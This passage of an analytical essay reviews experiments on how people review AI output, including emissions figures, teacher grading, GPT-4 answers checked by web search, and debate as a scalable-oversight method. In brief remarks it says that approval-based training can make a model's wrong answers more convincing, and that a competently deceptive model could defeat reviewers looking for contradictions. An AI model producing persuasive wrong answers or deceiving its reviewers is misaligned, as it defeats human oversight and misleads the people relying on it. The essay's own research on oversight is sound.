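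In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart. In the second experiment, participants with a 30-second time limit checked less carefully, and they rejected a faulty answer and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time.

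The experiment introduced money and feedback together, so it can't show which helped. The money gave participants something to lose, which raises L. The feedback showed them how often the assistant was wrong, which raises their estimate of p. Before the feedback, they had little reason to expect a well-known chatbot to fail half of a set of short puzzles.

Shaw and Nave attribute surrender partly to fluent, confident answers, but they never varied fluency. The assistant presented correct and faulty answers in much the same way, and AI-written explanations can make people more likely to accept an answer. To isolate fluency, the researchers would have needed a second assistant that gave the same answers clumsily. Their results are evidence of general deference to an AI that people have chosen to consult. That deference has limits even without incentives, since participants in the first experiment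 rejected 20.2% of faulty answers and 7.3% of correct ones.

### When polish is a fair cue

Polish can be a reasonable guide to quality if good work is more likely to have it than bad work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain this with the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is hard to fake. Clear, professional prose used to take education and editing, so it was some evidence of competence. Now an author can get it from a language model with almost no effort, regardless of how much they know.

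Suppose 20% of the reports a manager receives contain a serious error. When people write them unaided, 80% of the sound reports look polished but only 40% of the faulty ones do, because people who are careless with figures are often careless with formatting too. A polished report then has an 11% chance of containing a serious error and a rough one has a 43% chance, so it makes sense to spend more time on the rough one. Now suppose an AI writes the reports and 98% of them look polished, whether they are sound or faulty. A polished report then has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, the same as the overall rate. A manager who still assumes 11% underestimates the risk by nearly half.

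Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can tell fact from fiction when both are well written. They showed 81 people short academic summaries, some true and some invented but matched in length, tone and style. One invention was a silk-producing "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. When participants had no other information, they rated the invented summaries 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed."

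The experiment had no badly written versions, so it doesn't show that good writing made people believe the invented texts. The topics also differed, since the true text in this comparison was about quantum computing and the invented ones were about silk and matcha. Ratings near the middle of the scale may mean that people weren't sure. But if they relied on the writing, it couldn't have helped them tell the true text from the invented ones, because the researchers had made it equally good in both.

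Polish still matters in AI output when appearance is part of the job, as with a slide or a web page. Visible faults, such as a table that breaks off halfway or a summary that contradicts its own figures, are a good reason to check the rest more closely. But a neat table is weak evidence that its figures are correct, and training on human approval can weaken that evidence further by making a model's wrong answers more convincing.

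In scientific papers, polished writing may have gone from a sign of good research to a sign of weaker research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex language were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed publication, but among papers written with one, they were less likely to. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and complex language is only one kind of polish. Still, a reviewer who learned from older papers to associate sophisticated writing with good research would now give some weaker papers the benefit of the doubt.

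## Correcting a machine's figures in emissions reports and school grades

A figure copied from a table is either right or wrong, whereas reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a proposal has a flaw. Two large experiments used figures to study why people let an AI's mistakes stand. In one, online workers checked emissions data, and some had to put in more effort than others to reject a value. In the other, teachers re-marked a student's exercise after seeing a wrong grade that they believed came from either a colleague or an AI.

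### The emissions experiment

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants then marked the value correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.)

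The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without AI, and included four kinds of mistake that language models had made on similar tables. A wrong value could come from the wrong year or the wrong scope, contain wrong digits, or break a rule in the tutorial, such as the rule to use whole-company totals.

Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers varied three factors independently, which produced eight groups:

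- Early quality: the AI's values for the first three tables were either all right or all wrong.
- Effort: some participants could reject a value by simply marking it incorrect, while others also had to enter the correct one.
- Pay: half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. The AI's value was wrong in four of them and right in three, so a participant who accepted every value would have scored 43%, and one who rejected all of them 57%. Participants averaged about 67%.

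Reviewers rejected 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of those that broke a rule. If the four wrong values included one of each kind, reviewers missed about a third overall. They would probably miss more in ordinary work, where errors are rarer, because people are worse at finding rare errors.

Participants also rejected correct values. Only 21% accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry, which they could verify only by knowing how two methods of calculating Scope 2 emissions differ. A lack of knowledge probably explains both this result and why too few participants objected to the rule-breaking value.

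### Early errors and a bonus

Whether the first three values were right or wrong made no detectable difference to how people handled the other seven. This is surprising, since three errors in a row are a good reason to raise your estimate of p, the chance that the next value is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught more hidden defects just after a visible failure. But those failures appeared on screen, whereas participants in the emissions experiment learned of the early errors only if they found them.

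Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had a settled view of AI or judged each table on its own. The second explanation fits a task where the evidence is on the screen, because someone who can look up the figure for 2020 in the table has little need to rely on the AI's track record.

The bonus had no consistent effect either. An average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so its expected value was 7.5 pence for ten tables. Shaw and Nave's participants did reject more faulty answers when offered money, but they received 20 cents for every correct answer and were also given feedback. A bonus can't help people who don't understand the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

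### The cost of objecting

People rejected fewer of the AI's values, both right and wrong, when rejecting a value took the extra effort of entering the correct one.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports a regression for an earlier version of the analysis. On average across the other two factors, its coefficients imply that the extra step raised the odds of accepting a wrong value by about 24% and cut the odds of rejecting a right one by about 28%. If people without the extra step accept 30% of wrong values and reject 35% of right ones, which roughly fits their overall accuracy, people with it would accept about 35% and reject about 28%.

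The fall in needless objections and the rise in misses nearly cancel out. Raw accuracy was slightly higher with the extra step (68% against 66%), but the regression shows no clear difference. The evidence is stronger for the fall in objections than for the rise in misses.

A reviewer can therefore let an error through even after looking at it closely enough to doubt it. In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, c is the cost of looking. Objecting has its own cost, k, which the reviewer pays only after deciding that something may be wrong. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's judgement after looking, that the value is wrong, and let F be the loss from rejecting a value that is right. Accepting the value loses q × L on average. Rejecting it costs k for certain and (1 − q) × F on average. Objecting is therefore worthwhile when

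q > (k + F) / (L + F).

Suppose accepting an error wastes ten minutes and objecting needlessly wastes two. If objecting takes no extra work, the reviewer should object whenever q is above 2/12, or 17%. If objecting also requires a minute to find and enter the correct value, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance of an error would object in the first case and accept in the second, after the same scrutiny. The extra step shifts the criterion, in the sense used in the visual-search experiments. This fits the results, since people objected less often to both right and wrong values.

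The online workers, like the testers in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, had almost nothing to lose from an error, so even a few seconds of typing could affect whether they corrected a figure. A loan officer who must write a justification for overriding an AI's recommendation, but not for following it, faces the same kind of extra work, and more of it.

A reviewer who expects objecting to take a lot of effort also has less reason to check. Finding an error then saves only L − k, so checking is worthwhile when p × d × (L − k) > c. Subtracting k makes little difference when k is a minute and L is ten hours. It matters more if rejecting an AI agent's work means spending an afternoon redoing it by hand.

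Beck and colleagues predicted the effect from research on surveys, where people learn to answer "no" when "yes" brings follow-up questions. Besides the wish to avoid effort, the search for a correct value could also reduce objections. People who have to supply the value must look for it in the table, and some will discover that the AI was right and drop a needless objection. Others may suspect an error but fail to find a better value, and so accept a figure they would otherwise have flagged. Participants spent longer when they had to supply corrections, which fits both explanations, since typing takes time too.

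The researchers recommend having one group flag suspicious values and another correct them. Flagging a value then takes little effort, but the second group will have more false alarms to deal with.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. In Beck's regression, people with a favourable view (the median score or above) had 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong value than the others did, and 11% lower odds of rejecting a right one.

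The sceptics were more accurate overall, but that depends partly on how common errors were. If sceptics accept 30% of wrong values and reject 35% of right ones, the odds above imply that enthusiasts accept 37% of wrong values and reject 32% of right ones. With four wrong values in seven, the sceptics are right 68% of the time and the enthusiasts 65%. If only 2% of values were wrong, the enthusiasts would be right 68% of the time and the sceptics 65%, because nearly all the values would be right and enthusiasts reject fewer of those. The sceptics might still be the better reviewers if a missed error did much more damage than a needless objection.

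Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The regression in the dissertation, which splits attitudes only at the median, doesn't support that ranking. Compared with the fastest quarter of participants, the other three quarters had 42–48% lower odds of accepting a wrong value. That difference is larger than the one between sceptics and enthusiasts, as are some differences between ethnic groups. The researchers also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may miss more errors for some other reason.

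### A wrong grade with the answers marked

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each graded one five-part exercise in their own subject. They saw a list of which parts the student had got right or wrong, along with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The survey attributed this grade at random to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

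The suggestion was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four parts right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one part right and deserved a 2. Teachers entered the grade they thought was fair, and the researchers calculated the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

If a teacher who sees the harsh version raises the 5 to a 6.5, the gap is |6.5 − 8| = 1.5, so half of the original three-point error remains. A teacher who leaves the 5 has a gap of 3, and one who enters an 8 has a gap of 0. The average gap measures how much of the error remains, but not how many teachers kept the 5.

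Anyone could work out the fair grade by counting the correct parts and doubling the total, so the experiment tests teachers' willingness to overrule a suggestion more than their ability to find a hidden mistake.

### Where the 22% comes from

In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.386 points when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.586 when it came from the AI. (The paper's main table has 1.384 and 1.584.) The gap was therefore 0.200 points, or 14%, larger under the AI label, but Goulas and colleagues report an increase of 22%.

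Their figure comes from a regression comparing teachers. The estimated effect of the AI label is 0.264 points, or 19%, after allowing for county and subject. The estimate rises to 0.302 points, or 22% (0.302 / 1.386), after also allowing for characteristics such as age, education and how leniently each teacher had graded an earlier exercise.

A computer assigned the labels at random, so all three calculations estimate the same effect. Their results differ because the groups differed slightly by chance, and the regression is meant to remove those differences. The adjusted estimate may well be the best of the three, but it is imprecise. The AI label seems to have lowered the student's grade by about 0.10 to 0.50 points out of ten (95% confidence interval). That is 8% to 36% of the gap under the colleague's label, a range that includes the raw 14%.

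### Harsh and lenient errors

The AI label had no detectable effect on the lenient error. The table shows the average gap in each version and, in brackets, that gap as a share of the original three-point error.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Colleague's label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.384 (46%) | 1.584 (53%) |
| Lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.930 (64%) | 1.813 (60%) |

Lenient errors persisted more than harsh ones, whether the grade was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Teachers tended to grade generously, which brought them closer to the fair grade when it was 8 and kept them away from it when it was 2. They were about as poor at correcting the AI's lenient mistakes as they were at correcting a colleague's.

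The evidence that the label matters more for harsh errors is also weaker than it appears from comparing the two results. The confidence interval for the lenient version runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the label could have had as large an effect there as in the harsh version. The evidence for a difference comes from a combined analysis of both versions, in which Goulas and colleagues found a significant interaction between the AI label and the direction of the error.

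The trial's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a comparison between human and AI labels with 600 teachers. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors, although parts of the entry are not public. If the researchers decided only later to split the results by direction of error, the asymmetry still needs replication.

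The researchers also kept the suggested grade at 5 and varied the number of correct answers, so the harsh grade always went to strong work and the lenient grade to weak work. Teachers may have treated the label differently because the work was good, not because the grade was harsh. The researchers could have separated these explanations by testing both a grade that was too low and one that was too high on the same exercise.

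### Lower ratings and more deference

After grading, teachers used a scale from −5 to +5 to rate whoever had suggested the 5 for ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and for how well they understood the reasoning. They rated the AI lower than the colleague in both versions. In the lenient version, the gap was around two points on most of these qualities. Yet they left more of the harsh error in place when it came from the AI. Megalokonomou says in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan, 2026).

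Goulas and colleagues try to explain this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect each rating accounts for. For the harsh grade, perceived ability accounts for 0.218 points and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.300 in the main table. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated them separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on others. The estimates for the other three ratings could be due to chance.

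The researchers conclude that a strict AI seems competent, so teachers let its grade stand. There is some precedent for this, since Teresa Amabile found in 1983 that readers judged negative book reviewers to be more intelligent than positive ones. But the explanation is hard to square with the ratings. The effect that runs through ability is a product,

indirect effect = a × b,

where a is how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and b is how much a higher rating changes the gap. If teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's, a is negative. The product can then be positive only if b is negative too, which would mean that teachers corrected the grade more when they thought the grader was able. The researchers' explanation requires both to be positive.

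A weaker version fits the ratings better. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh than when it was lenient, so strictness may have made the AI look less incompetent. That could explain why teachers gave the AI more credit when it was harsh than when it was lenient, but not why they deferred to it more than to an equally harsh colleague.

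All five paths are negative for the lenient grade, which is consistent with the ratings. Teachers thought less of the AI, and those who thought less of a grader corrected its grade more. But the label had no detectable overall effect when the grade was lenient, so there may be no difference to explain.

The order of the questions is another problem. Teachers entered their grade before they rated the grader, so that the ratings couldn't influence the grade. But as Silicon Canals points out, someone who has just let a grade stand has a reason to rate its source highly, so the ratings may be a result of deference rather than its cause.

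Teachers also rated a colleague differently depending on whether the colleague graded harshly or leniently, but the AI's harshness or leniency didn't change how they rated it. Goulas and colleagues infer that teachers see an algorithm as following fixed rules. Perhaps teachers see a colleague's low grade as a personal habit that they should correct to be fair, and a program's low grade as a standard. If so, they could dislike AI grading in general and still hesitate to overrule a strict result, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

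### Who missed the errors

In the emissions experiment, people who liked AI, people who worked fast and people under 35 accepted more wrong values. Among the teachers, the AI label made a significant difference to the harsh grade for those who were under 51 (0.463 points), had a master's degree or doctorate (0.442), taught humanities (0.533) or reported high technological literacy (0.486). The difference was small and could be due to chance for teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science or mathematics, or reported lower technological literacy.

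The two experiments measured different things. Beck and colleagues counted how many of the AI's errors each kind of person accepted, while Goulas and colleagues measured how much the AI label changed each group's grades. So the results may not both show that younger people and those comfortable with technology are worse at catching an AI's errors, although they seem to.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes younger, postgraduate and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge the AI's harsh grade. The effect of labelling a grade as an AI's rather than a colleague's can't establish this alone. For example, if younger teachers left a gap of 1.2 points when a colleague was too harsh and 1.6 when an AI was, while older teachers left 1.6 in both cases, the label would affect only the younger teachers. Yet both groups would correct the AI equally well, and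 the younger teachers would just be better at correcting colleagues. The confidence intervals of some groups also overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain.

The two findings on scepticism are compatible because they involve different comparisons. In the emissions experiment, sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts did. In the grading experiment, teachers corrected an AI less than they corrected a colleague, even though they rated AI poorly and were, on average, mildly unwilling to let it grade. Sceptical teachers could still have corrected the AI more than enthusiastic ones did.

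### Missing comparisons

Every suggestion in the emissions experiment was labeled as coming from AI, so the results can't show whether people would have accepted more or fewer wrong values from a human assistant. The extra work of objecting probably discourages people from correcting human suggestions too, since survey respondents avoid extra questions even when no AI is involved. It is less clear whether the link with attitudes is specific to AI. If people who like AI also accepted more of a human assistant's errors, the cause might be a general tendency to trust rather than a particular trust in machines.

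The teacher experiment shows that much of the problem isn't specific to AI. Even when a harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, 46% of the error remained, and the AI label added about seven percentage points. All the teachers had to enter a grade, so typing an 8 took no more effort than typing a 5. The extra deference to the AI therefore can't be explained by the extra step that discouraged objections in the emissions experiment.

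Neither experiment had people work without a suggestion. Some of the online workers would have misapplied the emissions rules on their own, and some teachers might have given the strong exercise a 7 because they weighted its parts differently. The miss rate and the fairness gap include these mistakes and disagreements as well as any deference to the suggestion.

Because each teacher graded a single exercise with a wrong suggestion, the experiment also can't show how well teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones. A teacher who ignored every suggestion would have looked like an ideal reviewer. The experiment also doesn't show how teachers would review suggestions after ten exercises, once they had seen how often the AI is wrong, or whether they would leave a one-point error uncorrected more often than a three-point one.

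The same team has registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that addresses several of these gaps. In it, each teacher grades several exercises, some without an AI suggestion, and the suggestions are sometimes right. Another trial, *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), varies how strict the AI is.

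## Researching an AI's answer and trusting it more when it is wrong

The teachers could work out the right grade by counting, and the online workers could find most of the figures in a table on their screen. But when an answer depends on knowledge reviewers lack, they have to look for evidence to check it. Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do this. Their study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

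The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers. One Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*.

For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, with its reasoning, and set the slider again. The researchers told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Participants then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and set the slider a final time. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions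 so that a search wouldn't turn up the originals.

Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the funeral sentence, GPT-4 gave high priority to looking up the exact meaning of each verb.

### No better than accepting every answer

Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer were right on 74% of the questions. Those who also had its research questions were right on 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have scored 75%. Participants each spent around 16 hours searching, at 20 minutes a question, and did no better, because they rejected about as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones.

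A separate group of ten people answered the questions using web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106, and two got only 24 and 28. With so few people, the true average could be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. But the spread suggests that seeing the AI's answer may help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. The person who got 43 right missed only five questions, so they got at least seven of the twelve that GPT-4 got wrong. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, but web search could probably turn up evidence against at least some of GPT-4's errors.

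For each of the twelve wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. Every set had at least one such question, but they made up only 39% of the total, and 4 of the 18 on Lojban. Among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the average was 55%. A participant who worked through the list could therefore spend much of the 20 minutes on points that didn't matter.

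### More confidence in wrong answers

On average, doing the research made people more confident in the correct answer, which was usually GPT-4's. But it also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The study's charts show this rise in both groups.

People did distinguish between right and wrong answers to some extent. From the first slider setting to the last, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer rose whether it was right or wrong, but by a factor about twice as large when it was right. GPT-4's research questions made people move less towards its right answers but no less towards its wrong ones, so the questions didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

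Paying for correct answers didn't remove the effect either. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that they paid every participant $17.50 per question and offered the last 39 another $15 for each correct answer, a far larger bonus than in the emissions experiment. Those 39 still grew more confident in wrong answers after searching. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign the bonus at random, so we can't tell from this study whether the bonus made the effect smaller.

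### How a search can reassure without testing

A reviewer who knows nothing about surgery, but knows that the AI is usually right, should lean towards its answer before doing any research. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rely heavily on an AI adviser at first, and rely on it less only when they see evidence of its mistakes. In the experiments, participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The freelancers got no feedback either, so they had little chance to learn where GPT-4 went wrong.

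The AI's answer then shapes what the reviewer looks up. An AI that wrongly says a court would admit a statement as evidence may still define hearsay correctly and list real exceptions to the hearsay rule, but apply one that doesn't fit. A reviewer who looks up the definition and the exceptions will find that the AI was right about both, without having checked whether the exception applies. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling the first 67 participants to spend any spare time verifying specific claims in the AI's answer.

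Finally, the reviewer finds nothing that contradicts the answer and counts this as support. One participant, given a wrong answer, wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another, who was also given a wrong answer and had struggled to understand the legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

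Finding no contradiction can be real evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. As in the formula for when a check is worthwhile, let p be the chance that the answer is wrong and d the chance that a check would expose the error. If a search never raises a false alarm about a right answer, then by Bayes' rule

chance that the answer is right, after finding nothing = (1 − p) / (1 − p × d).

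GPT-4 was wrong a quarter of the time, so a reviewer with no other information should start out 75% confident that an answer is correct. The table shows how much that confidence should rise after a search for errors finds none.

| Chance that the search would expose an error (d) | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | 77% |

A surgeon who knows where to look might be in the first row. A lay person with 20 minutes is probably nearer the bottom and should hardly move the slider. To justify moving it from 75% to 95%, the search would need an 84% chance of exposing an error if there were one. If people misread pages and see contradictions in right answers as often as in wrong ones, finding no contradiction isn't evidence that the answer is right.

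Even a perfectly rational reviewer will therefore become a little more confident in a wrong answer whenever the search misses the error. But this can't explain a rise in average confidence across all the wrong answers. With d at 20%, the reviewer finds the error in 20 of every 100 wrong answers, and confidence in those drops to 0%, while confidence in the other 80 rises to 79%. Average confidence falls from 75% to 63%. It falls for any value of d above zero, as long as the reviewer judges d correctly. The rise that Recchia and colleagues found suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or to finding support for side points.

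Other explanations are possible. There were only twelve wrong answers, and the web evidence on some of them may have been unusually misleading. Participants may also have set the second slider cautiously, and moved further towards GPT-4's answer only after they had time to think about its argument. It would help to know how confident people became on the same twelve questions without seeing an AI's answer, but the study doesn't report this for the group of ten.

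### Other evidence on searching

Searching can also mislead people when no AI is involved. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* that looking up a false news story can raise belief in it by about 20%, mainly among people whose search engine returns low-quality results. They warn that searchers may fall into "data voids", where low-quality sources back up the false claim. The freelancers' task differs because a false news story often has copies online, while a mistaken answer to a reworded surgery question does not.

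The effect isn't universal. In one experiment (*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*), online search reduced false beliefs whatever the searcher's goal. The evidence that prior beliefs distort browsing is also mixed. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* compares people primed with a negative belief to a neutral group. Primed people with poor information skills spent less time on the search results and opened fewer pages that conflicted with their belief, but those with good skills did the opposite. A positive belief made no difference to browsing time or to how far down the results people clicked.

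Recchia and colleagues expect the bias to be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the judges are experts. Their participants were laypeople, the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and every question had two options. Newer models are right more often, which gives reviewers a better reason to trust them and makes their remaining errors harder to find. But reviewers today can use a second AI to check the first, which the study prohibited.

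### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered four-choice exam questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. People alone got 57.2% right and the model at its best got 65.6%, but people using the model got 75.4%. Participants described cross-examining the assistant, for instance by resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether its answer changed.

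Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that longer questioning helped. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people often answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

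By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole result. If people know the answer to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, they score 57%, as they did alone. Suppose they defer to the model instead of guessing, and it does as well on those questions as the 57.2% it scored when asked directly. They would then score 43% + 57% × 0.572, or about 76%, which is almost exactly what people using the model scored. The assumption about the model's score is generous, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

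The message counts don't prove that cross-examination was useless. People ask more when a question is hard, so longer conversations would go with lower accuracy even if every message helped. In a second task, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a long story. The model raised their accuracy from 48.6% to 76.8%, and conversation length made no difference. Hardly anyone could have known those answers in advance, so the gain must have come from something other than prior knowledge, such as using the model to find relevant passages.

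Answering what you know and deferring on the rest is a sensible way to get more answers right, but it provides less and less oversight as models improve. Let a be the model's accuracy and k the share of questions to which the reviewer knows the answer. If the two are independent, together they score

a + k × (1 − a).

With k at 43%, the reviewer catches at most 43% of the model's errors, those within their own knowledge, and accepts at least 57%. Catching that many adds 18 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90%, and less than half a point at 99%. The share of errors accepted probably grows as models improve, because better models stop making the mistakes that an ordinary person would notice. The reviewer also never assesses the model's reasoning, so they treat a persuasive false argument the same as a sound one.

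In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions on which this strategy would gain little. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, from the same four fields, and let them question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants couldn't look anything up, but the instructions explained the questioning techniques from the earlier study. On their own, they got 55% right, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model, those who received no further help got 69% right, significantly less than the model's own 75%.

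Recchia and colleagues report that participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what the model told them, or both. These 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, are the best evidence that lay reviewers can catch mistakes by questioning an AI. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

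### Arguments for both answers

Half of those 192 people also read the model's argument for each of the two answers before they began their own questioning. Reading both arguments gives reviewers a reason to doubt either answer, which addresses the problem of a search framed by only one. This half scored 73%, not significantly below the model's 75%, but the planned test showed no clear difference in how much the two groups improved.

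The arguments made people less deferential to the model. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would have moved to about 83% without the arguments and about 74% with them. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. But their stated probabilities were further from the truth overall, because the model was right three times in four and doubting it often meant doubting a correct answer.

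Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had less success with a similar method and a newer model, GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's first choice was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People tended to favor the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Some of these questions had more than two possible answers, so both suggestions could be wrong.

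A fuller version of the idea is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds and a person judges between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. About half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate among people judging claims about COVID-19.

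In both studies, the single AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 50%. A real AI system usually gives the answer it rates most likely, so always agreeing with it is much harder to beat. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged about 85% of the statements correctly before it read any debate. A judge who accepted those answers would have scored far higher than the human judges did after reading a debate. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published method that had helped human judges do better than judges did when a leading model chose an answer and argued for it. They recommend that researchers compare new review methods with this kind of deference to the model.

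However, a reviewer who accepts every answer never catches an error, so accuracy is not the only measure. On the freelancers' 48 questions, a method that corrected 4 of GPT-4's 12 errors but overturned 6 of its 36 right answers would score 71%, compared with 75% for accepting everything. It would still be the better method if missing an error did more than 1.5 times as much damage as rejecting a right answer.

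## Advice that suits the reviewer

The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had no reason to care whether a court would admit a statement or which verb to use at a Lojban funeral. Most people who check an AI's output care what the answer is, and many already have a view. They may accept an answer because it matches what they believe or because they want it to be true. These reasons are easy to confuse because people's beliefs and wishes often agree.

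When someone expects bad news, we can tell whether they check advice because it seems implausible or because they dislike it, which is motivated scrutiny. Suppose a man selling a flat believes it is worth €250,000 but hopes to get €300,000. He will look harder at an AI valuation of €300,000 if he checks what seems implausible, but at one of €250,000 if he checks what he dislikes. A seller who both expects and hopes for €300,000 would question the lower valuation in either case, so his behaviour can't show his reason. Many experiments have the same problem.

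### A test strip that never changed colour

The classic experiments on motivated scrutiny, which Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, did not involve AI. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of them. Participants put a drop of saliva on a test strip, supposedly to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The experimenters told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second got bad news. The participants who got bad news watched the strip a lot longer before accepting the result.

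In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with damning information about him, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning over cards, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Time spent and cards turned directly measure checking, and most of the later studies of AI lack such measures. But a wish may not have caused the difference in checking. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defended the role of motives but acknowledged that self-serving conclusions may instead seem more plausible to people given what they already believe.

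The test strip illustrates how far that explanation can go. Suppose people put their chance of having the deficiency at 5%, don't mind either result, and stop watching once they are 95% sure. Suppose also that a strip that is going to turn green takes 20 seconds on average, with the same exponential curve as in the earlier example of searching for a fault. People for whom green means a deficiency can stop at once, because they were already 95% sure they were healthy. People for whom green means good health expect a change and don't see one. After t seconds, they should put their chance of having the deficiency at

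0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−t/20)).

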